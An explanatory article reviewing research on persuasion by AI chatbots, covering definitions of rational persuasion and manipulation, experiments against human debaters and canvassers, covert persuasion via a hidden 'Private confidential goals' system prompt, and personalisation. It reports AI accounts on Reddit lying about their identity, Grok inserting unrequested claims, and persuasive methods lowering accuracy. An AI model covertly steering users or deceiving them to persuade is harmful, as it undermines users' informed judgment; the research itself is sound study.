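# Persuasion by conversational AI and the limits on what it should argue for

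## What does it mean for a chatbot to persuade someone?

A chatbot is a program that holds a written or spoken conversation with a person. Current chatbots run on large language models, which learn from very large collections of text how to continue the text they are given. Hundreds of millions of people talk to one each week, some of them about politics. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that the strongest models now change opinions in text conversations more than championship debaters and professional canvassers do.

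The word "persuade" covers several kinds of influence, and whether persuasion by a chatbot is worrying depends partly on which kind is involved. For example, a tenant might ask a chatbot about rent control, a legal limit on rents or on how fast they can rise. The chatbot might give her a fair summary of the evidence, or it might give her a one-sided case, either because she asked for one or because someone else wanted her to hear it.

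A one-sided case can enter the conversation at several points. General training on books, websites and other text leaves a model able to write a leaflet for tenants as easily as one for landlords. Post-training, the further training that shapes how the model behaves, narrows this range. OpenAI (2024) explained that its models could continue any text, but that it had tuned them on conversations so that they would play a single participant, "the assistant". Post-training also affects whether the assistant tends to give both sides or take one. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* describes the values the company wants its model to have and plays a large part in the model's training, though Anthropic concedes that the model's behaviour does not always match it. A developer can also train for persuasiveness. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues,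 2025) describes using a second model to predict how far each possible reply would move the listener. The chatbot then sent the one predicted to be most persuasive out of at least twelve.

Instructions also shape what a model says, on top of its training. A deployer, the party that puts the model to some purpose, can write a system prompt, which the model receives along with the conversation and the user normally does not see. The user can then make her own requests. OpenAI ranks its own rules first, then the instructions of the deployer (which it calls the "developer"), then the user's. If a chatbot gives a tenant an argument against rent control, the argument might therefore come from the model's training, the deployer's instructions or the tenant's own request, and might look much the same to her in each case.

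### Persuasion, rational persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion, broadly defined, is intentionally changing what someone believes, values or does by communicating with them. Some authors define it more narrowly. McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids*, excludes force, coercion and manipulation. By contrast, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use the term for both reasoned argument and manipulation. The broader definition suits the study of chatbots better because researchers can measure whether people changed their minds before anyone has settled whether the method was fair.

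Intention matters even in the broad sense of persuasion. McKenna imagines a person who defers so much to a political commentator that just learning the commentator's view on taxes changes his own. The commentator has influenced him, but it would be persuasion only if the change came from reading something the commentator had written.

Rational persuasion works only by giving reasons that the person recognises as reasons. The most careful account comes from two philosophers, Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, and McKenna quotes it. A speaker rationally persuades a listener when four conditions hold:

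1. The speaker brings the listener to adopt some attitude, such as opposition to rent control.
2. The speaker does this purely by offering reasons for that attitude.
3. The listener adopts it because she recognises at least some of those reasons.
4. The speaker intends all of the above.

The second condition rules out hypnosis, as well as threats and bribes, which create a motive for holding a view without supporting it. Mitchell and Douglas count something as a reason only if it is a fact that favours the attitude and the speaker states it explicitly. An invented statistic about empty flats is therefore not a reason, however convincing the tenant finds it. This matters for chatbots because Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 experiments that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

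The third condition excludes cases where someone's mind changes by accident rather than because of the reasons given. In Mitchell and Douglas's example, a caller urges a friend to replace her phone because it is insecure. The friend does not care about security, but while listening she notices how bad the sound is and decides to buy a new one. The fourth condition separates persuading someone from saying something that happens to persuade them. Mitchell and Douglas claim only that the four conditions together are enough for rational persuasion, and leave open whether every case must meet all of them.

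The fourth condition, which requires intention, is a problem for chatbots. Many philosophers hold that AI systems have no mental states and hence no intentions, in which case a chatbot cannot persuade anybody. McKenna considers three responses. The first two are to drop intention from the definition or to argue that AI systems do have intentions, and he finds neither promising. The third, which he takes from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, is to regard AI as a technology of persuasion, much like radio or television. The intention then belongs to the "purveyor", whoever runs the system, who uses the chatbot to supply reasons and intends the target to change her attitude because of them.

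This puts the intention with someone who can answer for it, but a chatbot composes new arguments for each person, so the purveyor may not know what reasons it gives or even what attitude it encourages. McKenna suggests that a general intention that the target adopt some attitude on the basis of some reasons might be enough. A company that only wants users to find its product helpful lacks even that intention, yet its chatbot may still push them towards a particular attitude. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this problem by defining persuasive outputs instead. They count a reply as rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape the user's beliefs, preferences or behaviour and does so through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.

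Manipulation works by bypassing a person's judgment or exploiting its weaknesses. Philosophers disagree about exactly what counts as manipulation, including whether it has to be hidden. Much ordinary persuasion mixes manipulation with rational persuasion, and El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the line between them is hard to maintain in practice. They describe a fitness coach who cites good medical evidence for exercise and also shames the client about their body.

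### Four answers about rent control

Suppose first that the chatbot just gives the tenant the evidence on rent caps. Caps can protect sitting tenants from sudden increases, but they can also lead some landlords to sell or to let fewer flats, and much depends on how the law is written. On Mitchell and Douglas's account, this is not persuasion if nobody behind the chatbot is trying to lead the tenant to a particular conclusion, even if the tenant ends up with a new opinion. The same words would be persuasion if someone had that aim. Mitchell and Douglas give the example of a climate expert who fairly lays out the evidence on both sides for a sceptic, confident that it will win her over.

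A balanced answer can also persuade someone for poor reasons. *Toxic online environments are what makes rational persuasion* (2024), a reply to Mitchell and Douglas, describes a layperson who hears opposing reasons about diet and cannot judge their strength. Something as minor as which side spoke first may decide what the layperson believes, and this still fits the definition of rational persuasion. A chatbot summarising the rent-control debate has to put one side first, so the order could sway a reader in the same way.

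Suppose the tenant now asks for the strongest case against rent control. The reply leaves out half the evidence, but she knows this because she asked for only one side. She can discount what she reads or ask for the other side next. It is doubtful that anyone is persuading her, since a person may want to hear a case without wanting to be convinced by it, for example to prepare for a debate. If she pastes the text into a message to her neighbours to change their minds, she becomes the purveyor in McKenna's sense.

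In a third conversation she asks only how rent control works, and the chatbot argues against it anyway. It may select the same evidence as before, but this time she did not choose that selection. Much depends on whether the persuasion is overt, arguing openly for a position, or covert, hiding the aim to persuade. If the chatbot calls rent control a mistake and explains why, she can see that it is taking a side and argue back, but she gets no such cue from a reply that reads like a neutral explainer and contains only one side's findings.

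Unrequested argument can be very easy to notice. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began putting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, as *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) recounts. A slight lean on housing policy would be much harder to spot, and it might be unintended. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) notes that manipulation by an AI system can result from a badly specified training goal as well as from a developer's wishes. If no one intended the lean, there is no persuader under McKenna's version of the definition, but the definition by outputs can still apply. The tenant's experience is the same either way, which is a reason to consider both definitions.

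In the last conversation, a landlords' association runs a free housing-advice chatbot and gives it a hidden instruction to argue against rent control. Velez and colleagues wrote a real instruction of this type for an experiment on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. They added it to the system prompt under the heading "Private confidential goals". They told the model to watch for talk of jobs, money, taxes or poverty, mention basic income in passing, and then add a sentence or two for or against it as a natural continuation, at most once per conversation. The researchers already knew each participant's opinion, and the chatbot argued the opposite side.

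The landlords' chatbot could also use personalisation, which means fitting a message to what is known about the individual. The simplest method that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2025 was to add the person's starting opinion, and their explanation of it, to the model's prompt. Suppose the tenant mentioned last month that she has to move in spring and dreads the search. The chatbot tells her that rent caps can reduce the number of flats on offer, and leaves out that they would limit her rent increases once she had found one.

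Somebody who knows a fair amount about the tenant now definitely intends to change her mind, and she does not know it. Yet everything the chatbot told her may be true, and all four conditions for rational persuasion may hold. One could object that the second condition fails, because if she listens partly because she takes the chatbot for a neutral adviser, she is not persuaded by reasons alone. Mitchell and Douglas instead argue that rational persuasion can itself be wrong, for instance when it leads the listener into error. Mitchell, writing alone, argues that a communicator who selects which audience sees which arguments is liable to mislead them even while using only rational persuasion, a worry that closely fits the tenant's case.

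Covertness is a matter of degree. When Velez and colleagues asked participants whether the chatbot had been trying to persuade them, people whose chatbot had the hidden instruction noticed only a little. They scored 0.13 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread) above those who had an ordinary chatbot, compared with 1.55 for people who had an openly persuasive conversation.

### How experiments measure persuasion

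The usual design is simple. Hackenburg and colleagues, in their 2026 comparison of AI with human experts, asked each participant to rate agreement with a statement about British policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then assigned participants at random to a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader. The median conversation ran to six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. Participants then rated the same statement again. A comparison group had a chat with a chatbot about a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive effect is

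*average final rating after the persuasive conversation − average final rating after the neutral one.*

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in politics, age, stubbornness and everything else, so a difference at the end comes from the conversation. The comparison group is there because people's answers drift when they face the same question twice. Adjusting for each person's first rating makes the estimate more precise.

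Suppose two groups start at an average of 50 on the statement "rent control does more harm than good". The first group averages 62 after a chatbot argues for the statement, and the second averages 52 after chatting about something else. The effect is the difference between 62 and 52, or 10 percentage points, which excludes the two points of drift. An average effect of 10 could mean that everyone moved a little, or that a fifth of the group moved by 50 points while the rest didn't move.

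"Percentage points" can mean the average shift on a 0 to 100 opinion scale or the change in the share of people who support something, and the two should not be compared directly. In the study by Velez and colleagues, one openly persuasive conversation moved opinion by about half a point on a five-point scale, or roughly 12% of the scale's length. They also reported the result as 21 percentage points, but that figure is the change in the share of people who would support a particular basic-income proposal.

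The average effect also depends on who is counted. Most experiments pay people to have the persuasive conversation, so they measure its effect once it happens. Velez and colleagues instead gave people a chatbot for everyday use over eight weeks and counted everyone whose chatbot had the hidden instruction, including the four in ten who never saw basic income mentioned. Support shifted by 1 percentage point. The difference between this and the 21-point shift in the overt conversation doesn't isolate the effect of concealment, because the amount of text about basic income also differed. The passages naming it ran to a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the overt one.

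None of these figures measures how the change came about. If a sound study moves the tenant 10 points and a made-up one moves her neighbour 10 points, the two changes count the same.

Defenders of free discussion have usually left that to the listener. In *On Liberty* (1859), the best-known defence, John Stuart Mill assumes that people can weigh reasons and correct their mistakes through discussion. This assumption has some support. McKenna, drawing on the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, holds that people are generally alert to signs that a speaker is untrustworthy or does not have their interests at heart, and that this helps explain why mass propaganda tends to achieve little. But the landlords' chatbot gives the tenant few such signs, and she has no easy way to check what it tells her about the supply of flats. If it is doubtful that a listener in her position can judge what she is told,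 is there still a case for letting chatbots argue freely, and what would it rest on?

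## How much do chatbots change people's minds?

If chatbots seldom changed anyone's mind, it would matter little whether they were free to argue. When people are paid to talk with them, chatbots shift opinions more than champion debaters do. But when chatbots covertly argued for a position during eight weeks of everyday use, users' opinions hardly changed. Much of the disagreement about how dangerous AI persuasion is concerns which of these results is the better guide.

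### AI against human experts

In their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to make the contest as hard for AI as they could. They ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion, using six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The first three experiments covered ten statements about British policy. Nobody told the participants whether they were chatting with a person or an AI.

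Four groups of human persuaders competed with the AI. The laypeople were 132 workers from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. The tournament winners were the best of 1,154 Prolific workers who competed to persuade people over four elimination rounds, and 87 of these winners took part in the main experiment. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose which policy statements to argue for and had about eight hours of paid research time. The 19 professional canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The most persuasive members of every group except the laypeople could win up to £1,000.

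The table gives each group's average effect on the 0 to 100 agreement scale, compared with a neutral chat, and how much further the AI moved people.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI moved people by about 13 points in every comparison, and even the debaters moved them only about two-thirds as much. Among people who opposed a statement at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

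Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each persuader in the first two experiments, because an average can hide a few exceptional people. Nobody matched the AI, and the highest estimate, 9.9 points, was for a debater who had received coaching. For the coaching, 43 debaters came back for eight hours and used a tool that showed them how far each of their conversations had moved the listener and what the AI would have written in their place. Their average rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. They trailed the AI by 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 after it, measured against the AI's results in the same experiment rather than its average over all three, which the table uses. The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write as slowly and as briefly as a person, which suggests that speed and length help explain its advantage.

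The AI kept its lead on all ten policy statements and in 45 of the 49 subgroups of listeners, so the result held across topics and most kinds of people, though it depends on the setting. The human persuaders were strangers to their listeners, and a friend or a family doctor might do better. They also had to type every message themselves, because the researchers had disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text. In ordinary life, a canvasser could paste in a prepared answer or talk face to face.

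In the fourth experiment, participants chatted by text with either Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, or one of 18 canvassers, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased giving by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, so the AI was more than three times as effective (an earlier version of the paper reported nearly three times). More people gave something after talking to the AI, and those who gave also gave more.

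Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may not carry over to real donations. This is a fair point, since giving away part of a small bonus is much easier than signing up for a monthly payment. Still, people did give away money, so the AI influenced more than their questionnaire answers.

AI took this lead only recently. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a meta-analysis of 121 experiments in which Huang and Wang found no difference between AI and human communicators in changing attitudes. Linch lists later studies of models from 2024 and 2025 that also found rough parity.

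### Elections and campaign advertisements

Conversations with AI can shift people's preferences between candidates, which they may hold more firmly than their views on policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. Conversations of three to five exchanges shifted preferences by more than video advertisements typically do. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautioned that it was unclear whether the effects would appear in real politics.

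The comparison with advertisements was also indirect. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that the figures for advertisements came from earlier experiments with different participants and settings. They tested both kinds of persuasion in a single experiment with 12,988 people. Some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video in which a person argued that illegal immigrants should be able to pay the lower college fees that a state charges its own residents. Others had a text conversation with one of four AI models arguing for the same policy. The video raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3.

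The chatbots also argued against raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour, but the evidence here is weaker because a technical fault left the video blank. Chen and colleagues instead used a result from an earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. They estimated that an advertisement moved 5.9% of people to the opposing side, compared with 13.6% for the chatbots.

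A second experiment, with 6,157 people, included newer models, bringing the total to seven, but did not test advertisements. Across the two experiments, Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok 4 was the least, though on immigration even Grok 4 did better than the video.

These figures are changes in the share of supporters, so they can't be compared with the 13 points on Hackenburg and colleagues' agreement scale. The immigration result is close to the 21-point shift that Velez and colleagues found after one open conversation about basic income.

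Part of the chatbots' advantage over the video probably comes from the conversations being longer. The typical conversation ran to seven turns, with 614 words from the chatbot, while the video lasted a minute at most. Comparing a conversation with a video is the right way to decide what a campaign should pay for only if voters are as willing to have the conversation as to watch the advertisement.

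### How long the change lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants in their first three experiments to rate the same statements again, and 2,782 did. Their conversations with the AI had taken place five to ten months earlier, usually ten. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Suppose a group's average agreement with the statement "rent control does more harm than good" would be 50 out of 100 without any persuasion. It would be about 63 just after the group talked to the AI, and about 52 ten months later. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from no effect.

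Two shorter follow-ups also found that the effect faded. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the shift in voters' preferences remained after more than a month. In a pilot experiment, Velez and colleagues instructed a chatbot to promote the benefits of social media, and the effect fell by about two-fifths in three weeks. The effect had almost disappeared nine weeks after they removed the instruction.

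A common doubt about such studies is that participants guess what the researchers want and change their answers to oblige. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that this would not explain the small difference that remained months later. But when they gave people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the conversation, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people donated.

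The fading may not matter much for a campaign, which can try to have its conversations in the last week before a vote. It matters more if the worry is that chatbots will slowly change what a whole population thinks. One conversation has little effect after ten months, so a lasting change on that scale would need many conversations, or a few that each had a larger lasting effect.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

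In all these experiments someone paid the participants to have the conversation. To study ordinary use, Velez and colleagues built a chatbot with web search, voice input and most of the other features of commercial chatbots, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. People spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups:

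- 1,422 people had a chatbot with the hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income.
- 1,106 people had the same chatbot without the instruction.
- 632 people also had the chatbot without the instruction, and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 of a point on a five-point scale where one standard deviation was roughly 1.4 points. This effect was barely detectable, with a 95% confidence interval from zero to 0.069 standard deviations. The single overt conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues compare the size of the covert effect to that of campaign advertisements on how favourably people see a candidate, which political scientists also regard as small.

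The researchers had done a lot to help the covert chatbot succeed. They chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits into conversations about jobs, bills and automation. They checked beforehand that their two models could change people's minds when they discussed it directly, and found effects of 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations. They also paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week.

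Even so, after five weeks only a third of the people with the covert chatbot had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary, along with suggested questions about money and the economy. By the end, 60% had seen a mention. The researchers estimate that reaching 60% without these additions would have taken another eleven weeks.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

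Velez and colleagues explain the result with a distinction political scientists have long made between receiving a message and accepting it. To be persuaded, a person has to do both, in that order. Researchers usually pay people to discuss a topic, which ensures that they receive the message, so these experiments measure only whether people accept it.

The covert chatbot did badly at the first step. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of its conversations. But the figures show that it did badly at the second step as well. Among people who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who ever saw the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only those people, then

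*average effect on everyone = share reached × average effect on those reached*

and the effect on those reached is 0.034 divided by 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations. If reaching people had been the only difficulty, that figure should have been close to the 0.36 of the overt conversation. In other words, failure to reach people accounts for about a factor of two in the tenfold gap, and the remaining factor of five has to come from how little the message did when it arrived.

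The overall effect was probably small partly because the message was only a sentence or two inside an answer about something else. The effect may also have faded, since some people had seen the argument weeks before the survey. Among people whose conversations had given the chatbot an opening to bring up basic income within a day of the survey, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations, about three times the overall figure. Velez and colleagues warn against treating this difference as causal, because these people used the chatbot differently from the rest.

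The researchers also replayed each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening. The third of people with the most predicted openings went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Weekly surveys found no sign of an effect building up. Both comparisons involve very few conversations, so little can be inferred from them about the effect of twenty.

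A company that wanted a bigger effect could make its chatbot raise the subject more often or argue harder. Velez and colleagues think this would hurt the company commercially, because users would notice. Even with the restrained instruction, people were slightly less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it (by 0.11 standard deviations each). They did not send noticeably fewer messages during the eight weeks, so the commercial harm at this level looks small.

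### Do the experiments exaggerate the danger?

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues that AI can persuade people easily but is limited by how hard it is to get them to listen. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. AI can write arguments for almost nothing, but the estimate includes the cost of reaching people, so the saving is far smaller than one might expect.

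Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looks for effects outside the laboratory. He reasons that if AI persuades better than experts and every campaign can use it, there should be signs of its influence by now. He finds none in the American midterm elections of November 2026. One campaign that used chatbots to canvass by text message reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

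Suppose the 1.7% of targeted voters who replied all moved by 13 points, as participants in the British experiments did. The average effect across all targeted voters would be about 0.2 points. Making the AI system twice as persuasive would raise this to only 0.4 points, while getting one voter in ten to reply instead would raise it to 1.3. The hour-long conversations are a misleading measure of persuasion, however. The median conversation in the British experiments took 14 minutes, so people who left after half an hour may well have been persuaded.

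Tadepalli's other evidence from the midterms is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on advertisements made with AI, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and polls in key races then underestimated the Democrats by about four points. He takes this as a sign that AI messages did not work, since otherwise the Republicans should have beaten their polls. But polls miss for many reasons, and the advertisements could have helped the Republicans by a point while other factors moved the election against them. Advertisements also differ from conversations. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, as Simon reports, a conversation moved people 41% to 52% further than a single fixed message.

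Tadepalli also points to influence operations run from Russia, China and Iran with the help of ChatGPT. In OpenAI's first report on them, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread among real audiences. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This supports the point about attention, but it is poor evidence about how persuasive the best models are now, because the report dates from 2024.

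Tadepalli calls what the experiments measure "easy-mode persuasion", because people who sign up for a study have agreed to pay attention, probably do not hold their views very strongly, and tend to trust what the AI tells them. Persuading people is plausibly harder through a stranger's text message or a bot account on social media. It is less clearly harder through a chatbot that someone has chosen to consult, because that person is already paying attention and has some reason to trust the answer.

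The trial about social media is the best evidence on this point. Velez and colleagues gave one group a chatbot with a hidden instruction to stress the benefits of social media for mental health, gave another group a chatbot instructed to be balanced, and paid everyone to discuss the subject. The slanted version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced one, five times the effect of the covert argument for or against basic income. The persuasion was just as hidden, but this time people were already talking about the subject. The researchers had not registered this trial in advance, and because they paid people to raise the topic, it too differs from ordinary use. But it is closer than the basic-income experiment to the situation of a tenant who asks a chatbot about rent control.

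Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, and politics, public policy or social issues in about 5.75%. They infer that chatbots have few openings to persuade, and add that people who raise politics are likely to be the most politically engaged and therefore the hardest to move. Still, the larger figure is about one conversation in seventeen, and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots each week. Velez and colleagues accept that an effect that is small on average could still matter in a close election.

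Some critics think laboratory experiments may understate what AI can do, because researchers have to behave ethically. Linch cites a study in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts changed minds more often than about 98% of the forum's users. In an earlier test by OpenAI, people rating the same model's written arguments had placed them only at about the 78th percentile. Some of the Zurich accounts lied about who they were, and one claimed to be a rape victim. Linch thinks this made the test more realistic, because people who use AI to manipulate others will lie too. However, the forum's users had asked for arguments, so the AI again didn't have to get their attention first. Overall, Linch judges that AI persuades less well in the world at large than the typical human professional, and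 he gives more weight to its apparently modest real-world impact than to the experiments.

Velez and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their eight-week experiment. Some made persuasion easier than usual, such as using a topic on which few people have firm opinions. Others made it harder. Participants knew that they were in a study and that they might come across persuasive material. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a developer could train a model to be more persuasive. The chatbot could also mention basic income only once in a conversation. A developer could make a chatbot lean slightly to one political side on every subject, which would give it many more chances to persuade people, though outside auditors would also have more chances to notice.

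The experiment also cannot show how people's views change when they talk to a chatbot for hours a day over several years. *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests that friends and partners influence people's views largely because they spend so much time with them, and that AI systems could have a large influence in the same way without being unusually good at arguing. Companion chatbots get a lot of their users' attention, which would matter if attention is what limits persuasion. It is therefore important to find out whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions for future experiments. If each conversation had a lasting effect of 2 points and these effects accumulated, ten conversations would move a person by 20 points. If each conversation only restored what had faded since the last, the person might never move far beyond the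 initial 13 points.

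## Does personalisation make chatbots more persuasive, or does the amount of information?

Someone who talks to a chatbot every day tells it a lot about herself. A common fear is that a chatbot with enough of this information could find the one argument she cannot resist. People had the same fear about political advertising before chatbots existed. It centred on claims that the firm Cambridge Analytica had aimed messages at individual voters in 2016, in Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union and in the American presidential election.

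The evidence so far suggests that personalisation makes chatbots slightly more persuasive, and that the number of factual claims they make matters much more. But most of the experiments gave chatbots very little personal information, so the effect of personalisation could be different for a chatbot that remembers months of conversation.

### Early experiments on personalisation

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the strongest evidence for the fear that personalisation makes chatbots more persuasive. Between December 2023 and April 2024, 900 people in the United States took part in online debates on topics such as school uniforms, against either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers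 instructed GPT-4 to use this information to make its arguments more convincing.

When GPT-4 had the six facts, the odds that people ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than when they debated a person who lacked them. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this does not mean that 81% more people changed their minds. Salvi and colleagues also report the result as GPT-4 being more persuasive than the human 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without the facts, GPT-4 was not reliably more persuasive than people, and having the facts did not make human debaters more persuasive.

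Comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal facts isolates the effect of personalisation. GPT-4 was more persuasive with them, but the evidence is not strong. If the facts had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in 25. GPT-4 wrote in much the same style either way, and Salvi and colleagues suspect that the facts changed which issues it raised.

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, matched messages to personality instead. For example, they had GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, write one iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". The more extraverted people were, the more they preferred the first. Matching also worked for openness to experience, but not for agreeableness. Matching worked about as well when people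 knew an AI had written the advertisements to suit different personalities.

Most of these studies measured how persuasive people found a message, and an extravert can like the extraverts' advertisement without wanting the phone any more. The results on what people would pay were mixed. In one study, people one standard deviation more extraverted would pay $33 more for the phone in the extraverts' advertisement. But when each person saw only one advertisement, matching had no reliable effect on what they would pay. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* tested real political advertisements from Facebook and found that matching them to personality predicted how persuasive people thought they were, but this too was a rating of the message.

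Other early experiments found no clear benefit from personalisation. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, report that messages tailored to the recipient were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, discuss their own finding that tailoring political messages to demographics did not make them more persuasive, but caution that better models or other methods might succeed.

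### Four ways to make a chatbot more persuasive

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalisation on a far larger scale, alongside three other ways of making a chatbot more persuasive. The experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues, and a typical conversation lasted about nine minutes.

The researchers personalised some chatbots by adding the person's starting opinion and reasons to the prompt. In more elaborate versions, they added nine further facts, such as age, party and how much the issue mattered to the person, and used all this information either to train the model or to select its replies.

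To study model size, the researchers compared models whose general training had used different amounts of computing power, with the largest using more than 10,000 times as much as the smallest. Many were open models, which anyone can download and train further. The researchers gave these the same basic post-training so that differences at that stage would not distort the comparison.

The researchers also prompted each model with one of eight instructions, chosen at random. One was just to be as persuasive as it could, while others were to give facts and evidence, tell stories or show that other people held the view.

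Finally, they tried two kinds of post-training for persuasion. One trained the model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The other had a second model select each reply, as described earlier.

The table shows how much the main changes added to a chatbot's effect on the 0 to 100 agreement scale. The figure for computing power is a prediction from the overall trend.

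| Change | Effect without it (points) | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| Ten times the computing power in general training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Instruction to give facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Selecting replies, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Selecting replies, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o | 8.6 | 3.5 |

Personal information added less than half a point, and no method of using it added more than one. The sample was large enough to show that this small gain was real. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even an effect this small can matter when a message reaches a great many people.

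Post-training could add much more, up to 51%. Imitating persuasive conversations made almost no difference, but selecting replies raised a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. Since Hackenburg and colleagues note that many small open models can run on a laptop, a campaign might not need a leading AI company to get a persuasive chatbot. Selecting replies helped commercial models much less, hardly more than personal information did. This may be because their possible replies differed less.

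The largest gain in the table is between the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute it to post-training because the two versions are thought to be the same size, though the researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed.

The instruction to give facts and evidence made chatbots 27% more persuasive than the plain instruction to persuade. Some other instructions did worse than the plain one, including "moral reframing" (fitting the argument to the listener's moral values) and "deep canvassing" (drawing out the listener's views before arguing). Both methods adapt to the individual, so their poor results are also evidence against the idea that AI persuades mainly by knowing its listener, at least with the models of that time.

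### Counting the claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the successful changes worked largely by raising claim density, the number of checkable factual claims a persuader makes in one conversation. When told to give facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Claim density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

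Something besides the number of claims must have mattered. Selecting replies added only 1.15 claims per conversation in the open models. At 0.3 points per claim, that would add about a third of a point, but the gain was 2.3 points. The first few claims in a conversation may have a larger effect than later ones, or the selected replies may have been better in other ways.

The 2026 comparison with human experts allowed a more direct test. The AI wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore ran a version of the AI that waited 92 seconds on average and wrote about 55 words. The AI's 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters disappeared (difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The slowed-down AI's conversations had about as many exchanges as the normal AI's, so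 people leaving sooner does not explain why it was less persuasive.

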